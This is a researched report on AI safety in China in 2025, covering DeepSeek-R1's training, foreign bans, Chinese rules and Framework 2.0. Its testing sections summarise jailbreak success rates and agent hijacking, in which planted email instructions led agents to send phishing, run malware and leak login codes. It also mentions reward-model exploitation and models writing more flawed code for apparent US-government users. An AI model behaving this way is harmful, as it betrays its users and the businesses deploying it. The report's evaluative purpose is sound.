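# AI safety in China in 2025: DeepSeek, CnAISDA and Framework 2.0

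## DeepSeek-R1's release and who governs AI safety in China

AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. AI safety in China drew wide outside attention in 2025. In January, DeepSeek, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2023, released DeepSeek-R1, a model close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming, and let anyone download it. Over the following months, China launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, revised its national framework of AI risks and added AI to its Cybersecurity Law. Observers disagree about how far this activity addressed frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, such as help with building weapons or a loss of human control. The evidence comes from tests of the models, official rules and their enforcement, and the conduct of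 companies, scientists and diplomats.

### The model and its training

R1 is a reasoning model, a large language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It is also open-weight: DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. By September 2025, users had downloaded R1 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek cannot recall those copies, and they do not include the "risk control system", the company's name for the filter on its online service.

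*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes the training. DeepSeek's researchers began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a general language model, and applied reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and a score determines which kinds of attempt become more likely. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Software scored them by a simple rule, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against test cases, and added a reward for correct formatting. Nobody graded the reasoning in between. The algorithm then calculated an "advantage" for each answer, (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation, where *r* is the answer's reward and the group is all 16 answers. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each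 right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes answers like the right ones more probable and answers like the wrong ones less so, within limits on how far one step can move the model. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and start again, although this stage of training included no worked examples of doing so.

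That stage produced R1-Zero, whose answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers added example conversations, further reinforcement learning, a round of training on selected answers and a final round that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, they trained a separate scoring model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the scoring model. Harmlessness cannot be checked as reliably as arithmetic, so the method that made R1 good at mathematics could not make it safe in the same way. Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as moderate and acknowledged that further training by outsiders could undo its protections.

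The most quoted number about R1 is its training cost of US$294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed with the *Nature* paper. That figure covers only turning the base model, V3, into R1. V3 itself had cost about US$6 million. Even the sum of the two is incomplete, because DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counts only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The sum is still low compared with the tens of millions of dollars that Scientific American gives as the supposed cost of rival models.

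Press reports in January 2025 suggested that people at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 was not trained on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages that include AI-written text. The company has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the R1 paper, thought other laboratories' replications meant that copying was not needed to explain R1.

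### Markets and governments react

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%, a loss of nearly $589 billion in market value, and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. Investors had assumed that leading AI required enormous spending on the most advanced chips, but DeepSeek had used H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with American export limits. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) recounts the fall and the wave of government measures that came with it.

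Italy was the first country in Europe to act. On 28 January its data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante barred them from processing Italian users' data and called their reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its notice, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). According to the lawyer Adriano D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing of Italian users' personal data*, the main provisions at issue in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation were Article 27, which requires a foreign company serving people in the EU to appoint a representative there, and Article 32, on the security of processing. DeepSeek appointed a representative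 in May 2025, after an order from the Greek regulator, but Christakis and Raj found that Italy's ban was still in force in late January 2026.

South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. It found that DeepSeek had sent the content of users' prompts to another Chinese company, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, without consent. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected the country's Personal Information Protection Act and withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February, though existing users kept their access. The company blocked the transfers and accepted the regulator's corrections, and the app returned on 28 April. Separately, Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in early February.

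Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems on 4 February after its intelligence service found that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable risk, and Taiwan barred its government departments from using the service the same week (Fortune, 2025). Both governments cited security. Because the bans applied to the state's own machines, neither government had to show that DeepSeek had broken a law. Insurance Journal (2026) included both bans in a country-by-country list that January and mentioned no repeal.

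US government bodies first restricted DeepSeek individually. On 24 January 2025, the Navy warned its personnel not to use it. The Pentagon blocked it on its unclassified network from 28 January, and the House of Representatives and NASA followed within days. According to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, the Navy later explained that its warning reflected existing limits on all public AI tools, including ChatGPT. In late July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security issued a much broader order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The order, made public on 19 October, told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any third-party services built on its models, and to buy no more of them. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek under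 the order, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security.

Most of these measures concern where users' data goes. DeepSeek stores prompts and uploaded files in China, where the authorities may be able to obtain them, and in January 2025 the security firm Wiz found one of its databases open to the public, with more than a million lines of chat histories and access keys. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that an organisation can avoid this problem by running the weights on its own servers. But the downloaded model keeps any tendency to help with dangerous requests, obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, or repeat the Chinese government's version of events.

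A few authorities did look at the model. When Virginia's governor banned DeepSeek from state devices on 11 February 2025, he cited both its failure to block harmful prompts and the risk of Chinese access to data, according to Digital Policy Alert. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek had failed to warn users about false answers, and closed the case in return for binding commitments. The Department of Homeland Security warned that the models "may contain malware", in a notice quoted in The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). But the security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, although it did find unsafe code in some versions modified by others. None of the reported grounds concerns loss of control, so a list of countries that banned DeepSeek is poor evidence about frontier risk.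 The bans also did little to slow the company outside the West. Christakis and Raj report that downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release.

### Who makes the rules in China

The Communist Party sets the direction of policy, above all through the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee. In July 2024 a plenum, one of the Party's most important meetings, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. Official study materials, which President Xi Jinping helped to edit, urged officials to prevent risks in advance. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk from later that year, Kwan Yee Ng considered this one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders. Plenum resolutions don't specify what companies should test, which depends on the state bodies below.

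The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes laws, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues regulations and directs the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads on the internet and has written most of the binding AI rules. Under its guidance works TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The industry ministry, MIIT, promotes AI as well as regulating it. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and works closely with companies, including those that signed safety commitments in December 2024. What these bodies issue differs greatly in force:

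| Type of text | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, subject to the laws | Regulations on network data security |
| Departmental rule | CAC, MIIT and other ministries, often jointly | Binding, subject to laws and State Council regulations | 2023 measures on generative AI services |
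| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binding technical requirements | Standard for labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract requires it | Security requirements for generative AI services |
| Guidance | TC260, think tanks and others | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued in 2024 |

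The documents in the lower rows can matter more in practice than their legal status suggests. The CAC's rules require providers of generative AI to register and to assess their own systems. According to Ng, those assessments in 2024 largely followed a technical document TC260 had issued that February. The document was not itself binding, but a company that ignored it would presumably have had trouble registering.

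The same TC260 document advised providers to watch for long-term dangers such as deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no concrete tests for them. When the committee began to turn the document into a recommended national standard, its first draft, in May 2024, did not specify these dangers. They reappeared at length in the Framework, which is only guidance. Ng argues that if regulators began to worry about biological weapons, they could add tests for them to the compulsory self-assessment. In 2024 this was only a possibility, because the binding rules had concentrated on social stability and data security.

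Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese titles of both the Cybersecurity Law and the AI Safety Governance Framework, and translators chose the different English words. The self-assessment that Ng calls a "safety" assessment is a "security" assessment in many other translations. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about a model that escapes human control, a network open to hackers, or a chatbot that produces politically forbidden text. The study materials of 2024 list AI alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, which is consistent with any of these meanings. The risks that a text lists and the tests it requires are better guides to what its drafters meant than the word itself.

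Much of what English-speaking readers know about this system comes from Concordia AI, the Beijing social enterprise where Ng works. It publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and a report series, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition appeared in July. Concordia also takes part in the work it reports on. It wrote a framework for managing frontier risk with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its newsletter covers the safety forum it hosts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It therefore has reason to present Chinese safety work as substantial, and some reason to stay on good terms with the officials it describes. Still, some of its findings are unflattering. In May 2026 it announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Readers can easily check its dates and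 translations against the Chinese originals, but its judgements about what a policy signals deserve more caution, especially where Concordia helped to shape the work.

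## Safety tests of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Most safety tests of R1 measured whether it refused harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. Testers sent some requests plainly and others as jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. The share of requests that drew harmful answers from R1 ranged from 0% in one test to 100% in another, depending on the questions, the language, the attack and whether a filter checked the conversation.

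### Early tests of R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1's release, the American networking company Cisco published a test of R1 that its researchers had run with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for a working jailbreak for each one. The program found a jailbreak for every request, at a total cost of less than $50. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* that the attacks succeeded on 26% of the requests with OpenAI's o1-preview, also a reasoning model. The success rates for the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek.

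Cisco's attacks succeeded against R1 on all 50 requests, a small sample but enough to put a useful lower bound on the true success rate. If the attacks worked on a share *p* of all such requests, the chance of 50 successes out of 50 would be *p*^50. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942, so the true rate was above about 94% with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to requests like those in HarmBench and to attacks like Cisco's. The test clearly separates R1 from o1-preview, against which the attacks succeeded on 13 of 50 requests, but not from the weakest of the other models, against which they succeeded on 48. If R1 and that model were equally weak, and the two refusals fell at random among their 100 results, both refusals would come from the other model about a quarter of the time.

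Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. But Cisco compared finished models that differed in many ways, so its test could not establish this. Cisco also sells a product for protecting AI systems and used the blog post to recommend that companies buy such protection.

Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, used far more prompts. They combined 14 kinds of harm with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, and wrote three prompts for each combination, 1,260 in all. DeepSeek's model gave 151 unsafe answers (12.0%) and OpenAI's o3-mini gave 15 (1.2%). But OpenAI's filter stopped 565 of the prompts before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted those as safe. The DeepSeek model was also a smaller version of R1 with 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama model on R1's answers.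 Guo and colleagues gave these smaller models no reinforcement learning, so the models missed the final training round that rewarded harmlessness.

V3 makes a better comparison for R1, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the two with 3,100 prompts in Chinese and English. The researchers, mostly at Beihang University and the security company 360, took their categories from the TC260 document that companies largely followed when they registered a service. Across the four categories they could score, V3 gave unsafe answers to an average of 9% of prompts in Chinese and 13% in English, while R1 did so for 22% and 62%. The 21.7-point gap they report between the languages is an average of about 4 points for V3 and 40 for R1.

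Some of these prompts concern political offences such as "regime subversion", so an answer that counts as unsafe here might be ordinary speech elsewhere. But politics does not explain the gap, because in English R1 did even worse on commercial misconduct (69%) and infringement of rights (66%) than on political values (60%). When the researchers added jailbreaks, V3 became the worse of the two models, failing on 95% to 100% of prompts in many categories, while R1 typically failed on 80% to 95%.

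Researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom got mixed results even without jailbreaks. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), R1 scored 71% on multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, against V3's 84%. But R1 refused 68% of the risky questions that followed, against V3's 60%, and the researchers counted none of R1's answers as harmful. A Canadian study, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), found R1 more likely than V3 to give harmful information. The researchers also got R1 to write jailbreaks that worked on other, better-protected models, so a weakly protected model can also endanger people who don't use it.

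### DeepSeek's own safety report

The paper DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025 contained no safety evaluation. The *Nature* version, published in September, came with a long one, and Scientific American reported that the company had added safety information in response to the referees. The new results date from after the model's release. Guo and colleagues took several scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, so those scores cannot have informed the decision to let anyone download the model.

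According to the safety report, the risk control system compares the user's message with a list of keywords after each exchange. If a keyword matches, the system sends the conversation to V3 along with 11 safety standards, which cover illegal activity and hate speech but also compliance with "local policies". If V3 finds a violation, the system can withdraw the answer.

For their main test, Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across the two languages. They then combined questions from this set with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal.

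| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control system | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 without its filter as "moderate", level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and judged that the filter raises R1 to a superior standard. The comparison with GPT-4o is reasonable on plain questions and in a test across 50 languages, where R1 without the filter scored 74.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 75.2. It fails badly under jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o. R1 also did much worse than V3 under these jailbreaks, but Ying and colleagues found the opposite,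 so the ranking of the two models evidently depends on which jailbreaks the testers use.

On six public benchmarks, R1 with its filter averaged 95.0, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without the filter it averaged 85.9, the lowest score in the comparison, because it scored only 35 on HarmBench. Guo and colleagues attribute the HarmBench score partly to copyright, since R1 would reproduce song lyrics on request. R1's visible reasoning also lowered the score. When they scored only the final answers, it rose to 58, not far below V3's 67. These figures support an earlier suspicion by Ying and colleagues that R1's exposed reasoning made it less safe than V3.

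The largest gap in the safety report is in frontier risk. The questions test whether R1 refuses to help with crimes such as terrorism and hacking, but not how much it could help someone attempting them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by an American non-profit, describes how Anthropic tests whether a model can guide people with little expertise through the main steps of creating a biological threat. DeepSeek's safety report includes no comparable test, nor any test of whether R1 would deceive its developers or resist correction.

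### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models responded to 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing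 emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The underlying rates of hijacking were also substantial. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models.

The rates were lower for political content. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to Ticong, V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so the tendency must come from the model, not a filter on DeepSeek's website.

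CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Like Christakis and Raj, CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen steeply since January, despite the models' cost and security problems.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as a national victory, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The work followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. This is a reason to look hard at the choice of tests and comparisons, but the central number is credible because DeepSeek's own figure for R1 under jailbreaks, published the same month, was 85.9%. CAISI has also since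 reported results that favour DeepSeek. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, although it judged V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models in capability.

### Is it fair to compare bare weights with filtered services?

CAISI tested DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, without the company's risk control system. Outsiders can use GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through services, which can include filters. This difference could matter a great deal, because in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, the risk control system cut R1's unsafe answers by 82 percentage points, nearly as much as the 86-point gap that CAISI reported between R1-0528 and the American models.

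But filters probably don't explain the whole gap. V3 without a filter gave unsafe answers to 36% of DeepSeek's jailbreaks, so R1 was weak even for a model without a filter. One of the American models CAISI tested, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. Its score would be the fairest comparison, but CAISI's announcement combines the American results into a single figure.

The right comparison depends on who is using the model. For someone choosing between online chatbots, it is between whole services, including their filters. DeepSeek's evidence that its service is safe comes from its own test of its filter, and a later outside result is much less favourable. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official developer interface and found that it blocked every direct harmful request, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. Either that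 interface had no filter or the filter did not stop the jailbreaks.

When assessing the risk from someone who intends harm, the relevant score is the one for the bare weights. Even that score understates the danger, because further training can remove the refusals. A model that resists 92% of jailbreaks therefore gives little more protection against such a person than one that resists 6%. The more important question is what the model can do once it stops refusing.

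Hijacking is different because the person running the model wants it to resist, and the attacker cannot alter the weights. R1-0528's poor score is therefore a lasting problem for any business that builds agents on it. The business can add its own defences, and others can release improved versions of the model. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version made by Huawei and Zhejiang University, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

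The American figure of 8% is not very reassuring either, because it covers only one common technique. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts. Cisco's researchers have since become more cautious about single numbers. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

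### Tests of other Chinese models

Chinese institutions test open models too. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, assessed 15 open-source models for coding, made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, a company previously called Zhipu AI. The tests covered malfunctions such as faulty code and misuse such as writing malware, according to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, and CAICT warned that coding models could enable large-scale autonomous cyberattacks. It rated two of the models "high risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT therefore published bad results for Chinese models even though its parent ministry promotes AI. Its regular benchmark is less useful to the public because CAICT does not publicly say which company received which score, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* from 2025.

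The coding tests are also somewhat unusual for China. A report summarised in the same issue of Concordia's newsletter found that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent. CAICT's work on R1 with the financial technology company Ant Group fits that pattern. It found that 6% of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of "content security risk".

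Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, concentrates on frontier risk. It tracks models from 15 developers worldwide in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Unlike CAICT's regular benchmark, it names the companies. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that Concordia's risk index had risen over the past year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the highest score any model has reached so far, so they rise when a new model sets a record, even if the typical model has not become more dangerous. For DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the index rose early and then declined for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.

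Concordia found open-weight and closed models broadly similar in safety, except that open-weight ones scored notably worse on biological risks. On a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only two American model families, Claude and GPT, consistently scored above 80 out of 100. The evidence on loss of control is less direct. Concordia relies partly on an honesty benchmark, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions, but a low score is at most an early warning.

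CAISI's next evaluation of a Chinese model included less about safety. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. The published results cover capability, censorship and adoption, but not jailbreaks or hijacking. Kimi's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's test, about the same share as R1-0528's, while its answers in English matched only 7%. A month after release, Kimi had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had a month after its own release.

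In 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen tested four Chinese coding models and one American one. According to its *What's in America's Code*, three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government, and one produced 130% more. Booz Allen is a major US government contractor, and testing a single American model gives only weak evidence of a difference between countries, but the finding is worth testing independently.

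CAISI tested safeguards again in July 2026, this time on a model that Z.ai had released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports clearly better results than those for R1-0528. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI applied the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. CAISI again ran the Chinese weights without filters and left the American services' filters on, but this time it stated this difference and warned that tests of Z.ai's own service might give different results.

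The questions and attacks changed between 2025 and 2026, so the two sets of scores do not measure progress precisely, but they do show that a Chinese company can release open weights that resist common attacks much better than R1 did. Other Chinese developers had not necessarily caught up. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but many more than the American ones. It refused hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits for known software flaws without saying why. CAISI rated its hacking ability as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out only four months before GLM-5.2.

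## Chinese laws, standards and policy documents of 2025

In 2025, Chinese rules required AI companies to label synthetic content and to show, before opening a service to the public, how they kept forbidden material out of it. No binding rule that year required them to assess whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or whether people could lose control of it. Guidance documents, above all the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, discussed those dangers.

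### Labels on AI-generated content

The Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content created the year's main new obligation for AI companies. The CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September together with a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets the technical details.

Companies must attach two labels to AI-generated content, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. On an image, the first label is text such as "AI-generated", in letters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side. On an audio file, it can be a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). The metadata label records that the content is synthetic, which company produced it and a reference number.

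Platforms must check whether content that users upload is AI-generated. If the metadata contains a label, the platform marks the post as AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and must check the apps' labelling.

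The scheme works best when people don't try to evade it. A screenshot loses the metadata, and anyone who runs R1's weights at home can produce text without a label. The measures forbid malicious removal of labels, but a platform that receives a file without one can rely only on its detection software. A provider may also omit the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility and the provider keeps a record for at least six months.

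The CAC began enforcement before the measures took effect. In April 2025 it opened a three-month campaign against AI misuse as part of Qinglang ("clear and bright"), its regular series of internet clean-ups. The first phase targeted unregistered services, missing labels and tools for swapping faces or cloning voices, and the second targeted content such as rumours, pornography and impersonation. In June the CAC reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, 960,000 pieces of content and 3,700 accounts. These figures don't show how well companies comply, because the number of violations the CAC missed is unknown.

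The labelling rules and the campaign deal mainly with services and their output. In an article in *Science*, which AI Safety in China summarises, Chinese legal scholars and industry figures, including DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, explained that the country's AI rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. On that account, the rules covered DeepSeek's chatbot but not its decision to publish R1's weights. The article proposed "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people might misuse open ones to cause extreme harm.

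### The standards behind registration

On 25 April 2025, China's standards authority published its first three national standards on the security of generative AI, effective that November. All three are formally "recommended", but AI Safety in China reports that registration makes them compulsory in practice, because providers must submit documents such as their lists of forbidden keywords and their test questions.

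The main standard lists 31 risks in five categories: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks specific to certain fields. Providers must address them at every stage by filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model, monitoring users' prompts and filtering the answers. The standard developed from a February 2024 TC260 document that required providers to have at least 2,000 test questions. Under that document, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It also had to refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so that a company could not pass by having its model refuse everything.

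The other two standards cover training data and human annotation. Their drafters added a minimum of 200 fine-tuning examples for each risk, but cut the share of annotations that must concern security from 30% in the draft to 3%. They also added checks for false statements in synthetic training data. The main standard now requires models that run on a user's own device to moderate content as strictly as online services do, though it is unclear how anyone would enforce this once the user has downloaded the model.

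The final standard, like the draft, omits the 2024 document's advice on frontier risks. A company could therefore meet the standard without testing for those risks.

### Framework 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. CNCERT-CC organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the framework's acknowledgements include influential state technical bodies, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but it reflects what a large part of China's AI policy community was prepared to endorse.

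The drafters sorted nearly 30 risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computer systems, application risks from the way people use them, and derivative risks from AI's wider effects on society. The third class was new, as TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has only the first two, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* credits that version with all three.

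Most of the document pairs these risks with technical countermeasures. For example, the drafters recommend leaving sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of a model's training to reduce the risk that people will use it to learn how to make weapons. They suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. For flaws that spread from open models to the products built on them, they call only for stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

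Commentators sometimes overstate how much of this was new, because the first version already covered several of the same dangers:

| Subject | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it | Names open-source models as a source of such flaws, and warns that criminals could use them to train malicious models |
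| CBRN knowledge | AI could help non-experts design, make and use weapons; developers should exclude sensitive data from training | Explains how models acquire the knowledge and how terrorists could retrieve it; repeats the advice on training data |
| Loss of control | AI might one day copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control | Adds a governing principle, an appendix on trustworthy AI and emergency controls |
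| Jobs | AI is changing "traditional views on employment" | AI weakens the value of labour and sharply reduces demand for traditional workers |

The passage on open-weight models is probably the most significant addition, because Chinese companies were releasing many of them with official support. Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models.

On weapons, the drafters mainly expanded their explanation. Models learn from broad collections of text that may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and some can also look up documents while they answer. The advice to exclude such data is especially useful for open-weight models, because users can train away a model's refusals but cannot easily add knowledge it never had. Sheehan and Singer read the framework as acknowledging that broad training data inevitably contains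 some knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. If so, filtering can reduce the danger but not eliminate it.

Version 2.0 attracted attention for warning that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. Apart from the sudden leap, the warning closely follows a sentence in version 1.0, though *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) presents it as a striking feature of the new text. The bigger change was that loss of control became more prominent. It came last in version 1.0's list of risks, under ethics, but preventing it is one of version 2.0's governing principles, and the new appendix begins by requiring that humans keep the final decision. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

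Besides effects on jobs, the new class of derivative risks includes data centres' use of electricity, land and water, the loss of people's ability to learn and do research independently, and emotional dependence on chatbots that behave like humans. Version 1.0 addressed its practical guidelines to developers, service providers and users in turn, while version 2.0 arranges them by stage, from development through deployment and operation to use. It lists more than 30 measures, including keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model and checking outside tools for vulnerabilities.

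### How the grading works

Version 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

For example, a regulator might reasonably grade as major the risk from an assistant that reads scans, proposes treatments and orders drugs in every hospital of a large city, because it acts with some independence, its mistakes can kill, and it affects thousands of patients. A small shop's chatbot that picks from prepared answers about opening hours would be low on all three factors. If the hospital assistant only typed up doctors' notes in a single clinic, its grade might fall to moderate, even though it would still be a medical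 system.

Both the hospital and the shop could run their assistants on R1. A grade based on use and scale therefore suits a finished product better than published weights, because nobody knows how the weights will be used. Version 1.0 had also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a threshold. That requirement would apply to a powerful model regardless of its use.

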